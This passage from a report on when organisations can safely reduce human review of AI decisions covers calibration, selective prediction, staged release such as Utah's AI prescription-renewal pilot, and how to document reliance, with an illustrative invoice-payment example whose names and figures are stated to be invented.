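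Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on work closer to the bureau's. On a quiz about charts and tables, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both averaged about 98% stated confidence, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84.3%. The study also tested six models on questions about a synthetic set of financial documents. All six were less accurate when they had to search the whole set than when they received only the relevant files. Claude Fable 5 fell from 89.4% to 77.9%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro from 85.2% to 67.5%. An audit of the automatic grading found that some of the study's conclusions depended on the grader, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, the bureau should test its system on client folders as messy as the real ones.

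A model's stated percentages can be inaccurate and still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. Across the 87 valid problems that remained, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. It solved 23.5% of the problems it had scored at 75% or more and 7.1% of the others, with an AUROC of 0.714. Open conjectures are very different from invoices, and nine successes are few. But the result supports having the bureau rank invoices by score, measure the error rate in each score band, and place the cut-off where the measured rate crosses 1.43%, whatever percentage the model has stated there.

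### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means using a model's answer only when it is likely enough to be right and passing the other cases to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for balancing mistakes against rejected cases. Coverage is the share of cases handled without human review. Raising the cut-off score lowers coverage and, if higher-scoring answers are more often right, also lowers the error rate among unreviewed cases. The bureau's unreviewed invoices have an error rate of 2% at 100% coverage and 0.5% at 80% coverage.

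*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that closely fits the bureau's problem. For a chosen threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and declining to answer earns nothing. The total is positive only if accuracy among the answers given is above τ. At the bureau's threshold of 98.57%, one wrong answer cancels the gain from 69 right ones. The invoice costs give the same ratio. Skipping review saves $4 on a correct payment but loses an average of $276 on a wrong one, which is the $280 loss that review would have prevented minus the $4 saved.

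Some organisations prefer to set a maximum error rate rather than minimise cost. They then choose the threshold that gives the highest coverage within that limit, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes as the central calibration problem. Conformal risk control is a family of methods for choosing this threshold from cases with known answers. It can guarantee a limit on the average error if future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

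Developers can also train a model to defer. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained one to answer "yes", "no" or "TBD", using examples of all three so that it could learn to recognise insufficient evidence. The model labelled 82.6% of 44,597 test cases correctly and did worst on the TBD class. The organisation can still apply cut-offs to the model's probabilities, and can change and record those cut-offs without retraining because they are outside the model.

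A cut-off set without using costs or test results can waste most of the benefit of automation. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a system that classifies defects in steel surfaces. The system sent an image to a person if its confidence was below 0.90 or its top two classes were less than 0.10 apart in probability. The classifier made only two errors on 270 test images, but these rules sent 237 of the images (87.78%) to people.

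Both errors had scores below 0.60. The model was right on all 223 images scored between 0.60 and 0.90, and the 0.10 rule flagged no additional cases. A cut-off of 0.60 would have sent only 14 images to people and still caught both errors, but adopting that figure after seeing the answers would be rash. Even for the 33 images that passed the stricter rules without an error, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy has a lower bound of 89.43%. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya describe their cut-offs as conservative prototype settings and recommend recalibrating them for production.

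### Two-sided thresholds

The defect system uses both of its cut-offs to identify cases that are too uncertain to automate. With a two-sided threshold, the system instead accepts cases above an upper limit, rejects those below a lower one, and sends only the cases in between to people. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) work out how to choose the two limits when an organisation can review only a certain number of cases. If wrongly accepting a case is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, reviewers should take the cases with scores closest to 50%.

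The bureau's errors have different costs, so its limits would be lopsided. Suppose each invoice has a calibrated score for the chance that it is safe to pay, a wrong hold costs $50, and reviewers catch 70% of errors of either kind. The bureau would pay without review above 98.57% and hold without review below about 11.4%. Everything between would go to a person. (If staff later reviewed every hold anyway, the lower limit would save little.)

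In simulations, Muric and Minton found that extra review helped less as reviewers worked through the uncertain cases. They also applied the method to a real record-matching system and estimated that the system could reach an F1 score, a combined measure of false and missed matches, above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs. Because the pairs had no verified answers, that estimate relies on the system's own scores being calibrated. It also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

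### Measuring the review path

An organisation that tests only the model knows how often it would be wrong if people accepted everything. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose testing the model and its reviewers as one system. The paper, mostly by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, gives a simple formula for the combined success rate:

coverage × accuracy of accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × success rate of reviewed cases

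One study tested confidence cut-offs on 16 AI systems that audited hospital records, using 750 cases. It used half the cases to choose a cut-off for each system and the other half to check whether the resulting policy met a 76% target. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on the first half, 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, which used only five different confidence values, the only usable cut-off sent every case to review. An organisation choosing between systems by accuracy alone would miss these differences.

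Reviewers' accuracy matters as much as the cut-off. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. The cases accepted without review never did better than that, so no policy could exceed 90%, however many cases went to people. They calculated that at least 67.7% of reviewed cases would have to end up right for the Sonnet 5 policy to qualify, and at least 80.5% for the GPT-5.4 policy. But they didn't measure how well reviewers did. Reviewers might well fall short of the assumed 90%, because a good cut-off sends them the hardest cases.

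A reviewer success rate, the share of reviewed invoices that end up right, is also different from a catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Among the bureau's 2,000 risky invoices, 92% of recommendations are right before review. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors and never stop a correct payment, 97.6% of reviewed invoices end up right, even though 30% of the errors get through. The bureau should record both rates, and it needs the catch rate for the break-even rule.

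The catch rate will also vary by type of error. A reviewer can spot an invoice total that doesn't match the order, but may miss a forged invoice with a plausible account number. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to choose which answers to check when there is time for only some. Each answer's score is its risk of being wrong, multiplied by how readily a reviewer could correct it and how much harm the error would do, then divided by the cost of review. This is the break-even rule expressed as a ranking.

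Park and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which answers to review. Half of the 720 answers contained planted errors, and there was capacity to review 20%. Ranking by risk alone selected about 43 correctable errors for review, while ranking by review value, which also accounts for ease of correction, selected about 102. No reviewers took part, and Park and colleagues set the values for ease of correction themselves. Ranking by review value also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to correct. An organisation that ranks cases this way needs another safeguard for severe errors that reviewers can't fix.

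### Where expected cost is a poor guide

The break-even rule works best for frequent, modest losses that money can compensate for. It is a poor guide to physical injury, because someone would have to put a price on the harm. If a death is priced at $10 million, a review costs $4 and reviewers catch 70% of errors, the break-even error rate is about one in 1.75 million, which is too low for any practical test to confirm. American judges have used a similar comparison between the cost of a precaution and the expected harm, known as the Hand formula, but they use it to judge conduct afterwards, which doesn't supply the error rate needed beforehand.

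Legal rights shouldn't be counted as costs in the comparison. An insurer in Arizona can't drop the medical director's review of a denial by showing that the review costs more than it saves. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) treats law, rights and safety as constraints, so an option that breaches one is ruled out however low its cost. The framework is conceptual and hasn't been field-tested, but its order of steps is sound. The organisation should first remove the options it is not allowed to use, then compare the costs of the rest.

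Expected cost is an average, so it also doesn't show whether errors arrive together. The bureau's 8,000 routine invoices produce 40 wrong payments in an average month, at a cost of $16,000. If there were none for 19 months and then a faulty software update caused 800 in one month, the average would be the same, but the bureau or its clients would lose $320,000 at once. The steel-defect classifier could also make many errors at once. Its accuracy fell from 99.26% on clean images to 38.52% when Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya added stronger blur, noise and changes in brightness, and a dirty camera lens would affect every image taken through it.

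Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional limit on a measure of tail risk, such as conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases. In the bureau's example with the faulty update, the average loss in the worst 5% of months would be $320,000, against $16,000 if the errors arrived evenly. The bureau could set a maximum for that figure and cap the system's daily payments accordingly.

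## Testing and staged release before review is dropped

The bureau can stop reviewing routine invoices only if it has good evidence that the system's error rate on them is below 1.43%, the break-even rate for a $400 loss. It can collect this evidence while people still review every invoice, since each review also tests the system's recommendation.

### How many invoices to check

If the bureau checks 209 random invoices and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1.43%. At a rate of exactly 1.43%, a randomly chosen recommendation would have a 98.57% chance of being right, and the chance of 209 in a row being right would be 0.9857 to the power of 209, or just under 5%. At a higher error rate, a clean run would be even less likely.

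The 95% means that a system with an error rate at or above the limit would pass the test no more than one time in 20. It isn't the probability that this particular system is safe. If every case is clean, the bureau can roughly estimate the highest error rate that is still plausible by dividing 3 by the number of cases. For 100 clean cases, that rate is about 3%.

Many good systems would fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% is well below the limit, but has only a 35% chance of processing 209 invoices without a mistake. A larger test can allow some errors and still reject at least 95% of systems whose error rates are at or above the limit.

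| Invoices checked | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 209 | 0 | 35% | 12% |
| 500 | 2 | 54% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 87% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 19 | Over 99% | 47% |

At $4 each, checking 1,000 invoices costs $3,164 more than checking 209. The larger test is worth the extra cost for a system with an error rate near 0.5%, since a failed test means paying reviewers for at least another month. A system with a 1% error rate is also within the limit, but it would usually fail even the 2,000-invoice test. The closer a system's error rate is to the limit, the more invoices the bureau needs to check to tell whether the rate is above or below it.

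If reviewers find only 70% of errors, a clean run of 209 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 2.04%, and the bureau would need 299 clean cases to bring that limit back down to 1.43%. It is better to check test invoices more carefully than usual, for example by having two people check them separately or by comparing each payment with the supplier's own statement.

The bureau should also set the sample size and the pass mark before testing starts. If it repeated the 209-invoice test whenever the system failed, a system with a 1.43% error rate would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A new test is fair after someone has corrected a fault, provided it uses new invoices.

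### Random samples of each type of case

The calculation works only if every invoice has the same chance of selection. Reviewers who choose their own test cases may pick the quick ones, and a sample from the first week of a month may miss the month-end rush. Errors also need to be largely independent. A thousand invoices from ten suppliers, each with its own template, are closer to ten tests than to a thousand, because a system that misreads a template once will probably misread it every time.

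Even a random sample may include too few cases of an uncommon type to show how often the model gets them wrong. Suppose 100 of the bureau's 10,000 monthly invoices are in a foreign currency. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten, and ten clean results are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. To exempt these invoices from review, the bureau would have to test at least 209 of them, which would take more than two months. Until then they should stay under review, however good the overall result.

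The bureau can't test every type separately, but it can concentrate on differences that might cause errors, such as language, currency, scanned paper or an unfamiliar layout.

### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah has applied staged release to AI that renews prescriptions. In October 2025 the state signed a one-year contract with Doctronic, an AI health company, and agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against it. The signed contract is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

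Doctronic's system may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must keep to a list of about 190 drugs. Before each renewal it verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label and checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. Complicated or contradictory cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

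Accounts of the stages differ. Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, after which the company would sample 10%. Healthesystems described doctors reviewing renewals for the first 250 patients before they were issued, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. The signed agreement supports Healthesystems' account, setting the stages at 250 patients in total, then 1,000, then a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals. The state later changed the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions, and only with the Office's approval.

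The change makes the test much more informative. Spreading 250 patients over 190 drugs gives fewer than two per drug on average, so a system that handled blood-pressure tablets well could have advanced with hardly any cases involving blood thinners. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals within one group, the error rate for that group would probably be below 1.2%.

The Doctronic agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks, so completing the 250 reviews doesn't show that the system passed them. Utah set figures for two later pilots. A fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the targets for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages for Nolla Health, which prescribes acne creams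 and gels.

| Pilot | Review before issue | Review after issue | Sampling | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

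A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires a person to take over the case from the system. Counting missed hard stops separately is sensible because one may matter more than several ordinary disagreements.

Legion's targets are stricter than Nolla's but still leave some uncertainty. Legion can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as about 3.6%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 would lower that limit to about 1.6%. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the stage after issue, when patients are already receiving medicines that no doctor has approved individually.

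### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. The board also said that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, so renewals are not routine. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them.

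The state refused a day later. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

This was a reasonable answer to the demand for suspension, but it didn't settle the larger disagreement. Having a doctor approve every renewal makes the current stage safer but doesn't show that the system would be safe on its own. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

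### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. Reviewers considered 69% of the system's referrals to a doctor appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

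Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. A second doctor looked at the case when the first wanted more information. The doctors were Doctronic's own and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review.

No serious safety incident had come to the state's attention after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor to moderate. This is reassuring, but doctors were approving every renewal, so the results don't measure how often the system would have caused harm without their review.

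Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in the first stage. The partnership's original term ended in October 2026, and the Office had to decide whether to extend it. HealthDay reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme and dropped two drugs, but did not mention any move to renewals without prior review. The published results therefore come entirely from a period when nobody acted on the system's output without human review.

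### Agreement and correctness

A doctor can agree with the system when both are wrong. In the Utah results, the doctors judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, which didn't necessarily include the patient's full health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what may be missing: recent kidney tests, a new diagnosis, or a note that another doctor has stopped the medicine. If the missing fact would have ruled out the renewal, a doctor without the record is no more likely than the system to know about it.

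The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, but not require either for renewal. It argued that many pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without full records. That is a fair argument about whether the service meets existing practice, but it doesn't make agreement a measure of accuracy. The Office also accepts in its memorandum that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

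Careless reviewers also raise the agreement rate. The bureau's risky invoices have an 8% error rate. Reviewers who catch 70% of those errors and never stop a correct payment will agree with the system 94.4% of the time. If they catch only 10%, they will agree 99.2% of the time, which would meet Legion's stricter target. An organisation that uses agreement as its pass mark could advance because its reviewers have stopped paying attention.

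The 97% figure has a different weakness. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had reservations, so this step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also give the second doctor a random sample of the renewals the first approved.

Disagreement doesn't prove error either. A doctor who asks for a blood test may be overcautious, and doctors disagree with each other. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. This makes the 91% look better, because perfect agreement was never likely. But two doctors who see the same incomplete file can also miss the same problem.

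The 91% figure supports continuing the pilot with a doctor reviewing every renewal and investigating the other 9% of cases, but it doesn't support dropping the review. If the figure had come from 200 recommendations, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 94%, and even at 94%, doctors would have wanted something more in about one case in 17. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many of the renewals in the 9% would have harmed a patient, and how many in the 91% should have been stopped.

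To measure correctness, an organisation needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's reaction to the AI system's answer. It can ask experts to decide a random set of cases from the full file, without seeing the system's recommendation. It can also plant known errors and measure what share reviewers catch, or wait to see how the decisions turn out. Waiting is more practical for the bureau, because a supplier's statement will usually show within weeks whether a payment was right, while a poor renewal may do no visible harm for years.

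Doctors thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious, which makes it tempting to loosen the system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the additional approvals would need their own test, because the earlier results would describe a different system and the new approvals would come from cases the earlier version had escalated as too doubtful. The state told the public that it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

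### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, an English law firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts, similarly planned to check every document at first and later move to sampling based on risk. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced in May 2025 that it had authorised the firm. The system helps clients pursue debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It is not allowed to propose case law, which language models sometimes invent, and it needs the client's approval before each step.

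As in Utah, a narrow task and full initial review limit what can go wrong. Client approval protects less than it may appear to, because a client will recognise the wrong amount on an invoice but may not notice a mistake about court procedure. A lawyer still has to test for procedural mistakes.

Risk-based sampling uses reviewers' time better than the flat percentage in the Doctronic agreement, under which a 5% sample of 200 renewals would be only ten cases. But a firm that checks risky documents more often has to correct for this when it estimates its overall error rate. Suppose a firm produces 900 standard letters and 100 complex claims in a month, and finds one error in 100 letters and five in 50 claims. The error rate in the combined sample is 4%, but applying each group's rate to its monthly total gives an estimate of nine wrong letters and ten wrong claims, or 1.9% of all documents.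 The firm should also look at the two groups separately, since a 10% error rate in the claims is a reason to review all of them again.

### Conditions for advancing, pausing and returning to full review

The bureau could release its 8,000 routine monthly invoices in three stages:

| Stage | Review | Condition for advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Before payment | Every invoice | At most seven errors in careful checks of 1,000 random invoices; a separate pass for each uncommon type |
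| After payment | A random 1,000 invoices, each within two days of payment; the other 7,000 still before payment | At most seven errors, and no payment that should have gone to a reviewer under the class rules |
| Sampling | 200 random payments a month | None: sampling continues |

Releasing only 1,000 invoices in the middle stage limits the damage if the first test was misleading. At an error rate of 0.5%, the bureau would expect five wrong payments, costing $2,000 in total. The stage can also reveal problems that earlier review can't. Reviewers may have been fixing problems before payment that nobody counted as AI errors, and fraudsters may change their behaviour once they realise nobody is checking.

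Advancement should depend on results rather than time elapsed. Under the Utah Office's stated policy, a missed benchmark stops the advance. For its newer pilots in diagnosis and treatment, a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event also triggers an immediate return to review of every case. This is a good rule for the bureau too, because one payment to a fraudulent account is enough reason to pause, without waiting for a statistically convincing number of them.

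Smaller errors need a numerical trigger. If the bureau pauses whenever a monthly sample of 200 has four or more errors, a system with a 0.5% error rate will cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 2%, the trigger has a 57% chance of causing a pause in any one month, so the problem could easily continue into a second month. A lower trigger would catch it sooner but cause more false alarms.

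During a pause, people review every routine invoice before payment while someone looks for the cause. If the fault affects one supplier's template, the bureau can keep reviewing those invoices and stop reviewing the rest. If it can't find the cause, or a larger sample shows that the error rate is no longer clearly below 1.43%, the whole class goes back to the first stage and has to pass again. The same should happen when the vendor supplies a new model, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

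All of this depends on reviewers being available. Full review of the routine invoices costs $32,000 a month, and a bureau that has dismissed its reviewers can't resume it immediately. A bureau should either keep enough trained staff to cover a pause or tell clients in advance that a pause will delay payments.

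## What to write down, and who signs it

Once its routine invoices have passed their tests, the bureau needs a reliance record, a document that states what staff may now do without review, why, and who agreed to it. The most detailed published model comes from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body whose members value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs. Its *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out record-keeping duties that have applied to RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. Oregon's state government issued much lighter rules in June 2026.

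### What surveyors must record

The RICS standard covers only AI output that has a "material impact" on a surveying service. Examples include a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on when writing a report, a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to check for a fault. Using AI to manage room bookings would normally fall outside the standard, but RICS's guidance page for members, *Responsible use of AI*, warns that using AI to write emails to clients may be covered.

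A firm that finds a material impact must record the finding and its reasons. It doesn't have to record a finding of no material impact, but a regulator is more likely to question that finding because it takes the use outside the standard. RICS's tribunal has the final word on whether an impact was material. A firm would therefore be wise to write a sentence or two on why it considers a use immaterial.

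Before it uses a system that will have a material impact, the firm must also assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool. It must consider the task, the alternatives, the risks to data, the likelihood and consequences of errors and bias, and any available information on environmental impact and effects on stakeholders. One standing statement can cover every job of the same kind. For the bureau, the obvious alternative is ordinary software that pays an invoice only when it matches the order and the delivery note. COSO advises organisations to consider such software first, because it is sometimes more reliable than generative AI.

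The firm then keeps a register of its AI systems, which must give each system's purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review. The standard doesn't require the register to include the model version, the person responsible or the outputs that staff may use unchecked. Separate policies must set out responsibilities and the role of human judgement, so a reader may need several documents to work out what a surveyor was allowed to do.

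A risk register covers at least four risks: bias, wrong outputs, gaps in what the firm knows about the system, and the system's retention or use of the firm's data. For each one, the firm records the likelihood and impact, its plan for handling the risk, how much risk it will accept, and a rating such as red, amber or green. The staff who make decisions about AI must update the register at least quarterly. Before buying a system, the firm must also send the supplier written questions on topics such as training data and liability, and record how far anyone has tested the system in practice. If the supplier doesn't answer, the firm enters the missing information as a risk. This will happen often because, according to RICS, vendors tend to call a product "AI-powered" without explaining which functions use AI.

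The most demanding record is a written decision on whether an output is reliable. It must contain:

- any relevant assumptions;
- the main concerns about reliability, including the underlying data;
- the reason for each concern;
- whether anything could lessen it;
- the effect on overall reliability, with a conclusion on whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose.

For example, an AI summary of a lease might miss an unusual break clause, which lets one side end the lease early. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust of RICS use this case to show why a summary isn't yet advice. In the written decision, the surveyor might state the assumption that the scanned lease is complete, name the break clause as a concern because summaries can drop unusual terms, and conclude that the summary is usable once someone has read that clause in the original.

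A qualified, named surveyor must prepare the decision or supervise its preparation, and accept responsibility for the output's use. RICS wants a name so that someone can explain the decision later. If the output isn't fit for its purpose, the surveyor or firm must tell the client so in writing, with reasons. According to RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard*, firms must keep the registers, while both firms and individual members must make reliability decisions.

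### The exception for high-volume outputs

The standard makes an exception when a firm uses AI to automate outputs or produce them in large numbers. Pullinger and Rowlands accept that examining each output and writing a decision about it is then "generally neither necessary nor proportionate". The firm must instead check random samples, which the standard calls dip samples, at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output.

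This exception is meant for work like the bureau's payments. If a written decision took five minutes, writing one for each of the 8,000 routine invoices would take about 667 hours a month, or the time of four full-time employees.

But the exception leaves the hardest choices to the firm. It doesn't define a high volume or specify how many outputs to sample, how often, or how many errors should end the arrangement. A firm could check five outputs a year and argue that it had followed the wording. The exception also produces the least paperwork for the outputs people check least closely. If the bureau samples 200 of its 8,000 routine payments, it is accountable for the other 7,800 without a written judgement on any of them individually. It therefore needs a record for the whole class that gives its reasons for trusting those payments.

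### Oregon's lighter rules

Oregon's rules on documenting human review require an agency to write down what people should review in a system's output, who may review it and who gives final approval. The agency keeps a log of individual reviews only if it considers one appropriate, and audits the log only if the use calls for it. In many cases an ordinary approval is enough, such as signing a document, sending it or closing a ticket.

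For low-risk internal work, the reviewer checks the facts that would cause harm if wrong, including names, dates, amounts and any conclusions. Before releasing the output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". One person takes responsibility, as with RICS's named surveyor, but doesn't have to write an explanation.

The State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026) requires more before a system goes into use. An agency must describe the risks of each proposed use, its safeguards, how it will test the system beforehand and audit it afterwards, and what would trigger another test. It must provide further documents if the use is higher-risk, meaning that it serves the public, involves confidential data or could affect people's rights or safety. The state's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) include pass marks for testing,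 conditions for withdrawing the system and, for public-facing uses, a published summary with the model version and a dated list of changes. Many of the detailed specifications are still in development.

The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) covers only generative and agentic AI, and excludes systems that use only statistical modelling or machine learning. The US bank guidance does roughly the reverse, excluding generative and agentic AI. An organisation that copied its scope from either would leave some of its automated decisions without a record, so the bureau should use the same record for both kinds of system.

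### How much to record

The best argument for RICS's approach is that a surveyor who must write down a concern has to look for one. Sawhney and colleagues add that the decision isn't new work, since surveyors already had a duty to judge the information they use. They also argue that clients and insurers can rely on AI output only because of the surveyor's documented judgement. They cite a public database that had collected more than 1,300 cases of AI hallucination by early 2026, typically involving invented material submitted to a court. Those cases are good evidence that professionals should check AI output, but weaker evidence for requiring written decisions, because a lawyer who never looked up a citation could still have written that it was reliable.

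Staff are more likely to follow Oregon's approach because an approval in an existing system already records a name and a date, which they would have to enter again in a separate log. However, a sent email shows only that somebody sent it. Oregon partly makes up for this by having agencies specify beforehand what the reviewer must check, so a later reader knows what the approval was supposed to mean.

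Neither the RICS standard nor Oregon's rules cite evidence that one form of record leads to fewer mistakes, but the cost of recording too much is easier to estimate. If reviewers at the bureau had to write a note on every invoice, and this raised the cost of a review from $4 to $6, the break-even error rate for a $400 loss would rise from 1.43% to 2.14%. Invoices with a 2% error rate, which had been worth reviewing, would then go out unchecked. People who write the same kind of note hundreds of times a week will also start pasting in standard wording, which makes it harder to find the few notes that matter.

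The Financial Reporting Council (FRC, 2025), which regulates UK auditors, expects "proportionate, appropriate documentation" of AI tools. XBRL International reports that the FRC's guidance distinguishes between records an audit firm holds centrally and notes in an individual audit's file. The Accountant says the approach is meant to avoid excessive detail. A firm can explain once, in its central records, why it trusts a tool, and use each audit file for whatever is specific to that audit.

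The bureau could do the same. Its central reliance record would contain the reasons, tests and approvals for the whole class of routine payments. For each invoice, the payment software would automatically store the recommendation, the model version, the version of the reliance record in force and the name of any reviewer. A reviewer would write a note only after overruling the system or making an exception. COSO says the purpose of such documentation is "traceability, not paperwork". A later reader should be able to see what the organisation evaluated, who approved it and when it changed.

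### A completed reliance record

The table below has the twelve fields a usable record needs, filled in for the bureau's routine payments. It is version 2 of the record, and version 1 covered the after-payment stage in November 2026. The names, dates and test results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Staff may release payment of a routine invoice without review when the system recommends "pay". They may not add a supplier or change bank details under this permission. |
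| Model version | Vendor's invoice model, release 4.2, with version 7 of the bureau's instructions to it. |
| Excluded cases | Suppliers the client has used for less than two years; bank details that changed in the past 90 days; invoices with unusual features; foreign-currency invoices, until they pass their own test; clients whose contracts require review. |
| Limit | $1,143 per invoice, $5,000 per supplier per month and $200,000 a day in total. Anything above a limit goes to a reviewer. |
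| Reasons | A review costs $4, a wrong payment costs $400 on average and reviewers catch 70% of errors, so the break-even error rate is 1.43%. The invoice limit assumes an error rate of 0.5%. |
| Test evidence | October: 5 errors in 1,000 random invoices, all checked before payment. November: 4 errors in 1,000, all checked after payment, and none that should have gone to a reviewer. |
| Accepted error rate | Expected: 0.5%, or 40 wrong payments and $16,000 a month on 8,000 invoices. Maximum: 1.43%, or about 114 wrong payments and $46,000. Clients bear the loss first. |
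| Owner | Ruth Halloran, payments manager. Deputy: Imran Sethi. |
| Approvers | Marta Lindqvist, finance director, and Joseph Adeyemi, head of risk. Both signed on 1 December 2026. |
| Expiry date | 31 May 2027. Full review resumes the next day unless the approvers have signed a new version. |
| Stop conditions | One payment to a fraudulent account; four or more errors in the monthly sample of 200; any change to the model or its instructions. Anyone on the payments team may stop unreviewed payments. Only the approvers may restart them. |
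| Exceptions | 3 December 2026: one client's invoices return to full review until 18 December while it changes its accounting software. Ordered by Ruth Halloran. |

The permitted action should be narrow enough that a clerk can tell what it excludes. Someone could reasonably read "invoice processing", for example, as covering a change of bank details. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies warn that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk and may call for further analysis, and a vague entry makes such use hard to notice.

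The model version includes the bureau's own instructions to the model, because a small change in their wording can alter the recommendations as much as a new model can. COSO advises organisations to keep a version history of prompts and similar settings, with approvals and a plan for undoing changes. If the vendor won't disclose the version, the bureau should record this and the dates of its tests, so that nobody assumes the tested model is still in use.

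The reasons include the figures so that someone else can redo the calculation. If wages rise and a review costs $5, the break-even rate becomes 1.79%. A later reader can't recalculate anything from a reason such as "in line with industry practice". The bureau should also note the main alternative it rejected, as RICS firms have to consider, because a new manager may otherwise spend weeks re-examining it.

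An accepted error rate is easier to judge as a number of payments and a sum of money. An approver may sign for 1.43% without much thought, but is more likely to ask questions about 114 wrong payments and $46,000 a month. The entry gives both an expected rate, which the tests support, and a maximum rate, at which the permission stops making financial sense.

The expiry date is stricter than the review date in the RICS register. If everybody forgets a review date, the firm keeps using the system. When the bureau's permission expires, staff must go back to reviewing every invoice, which gives managers a strong reason to remember the date. But a missed signature could delay thousands of payments, so the owner should start the next round of testing well before May.

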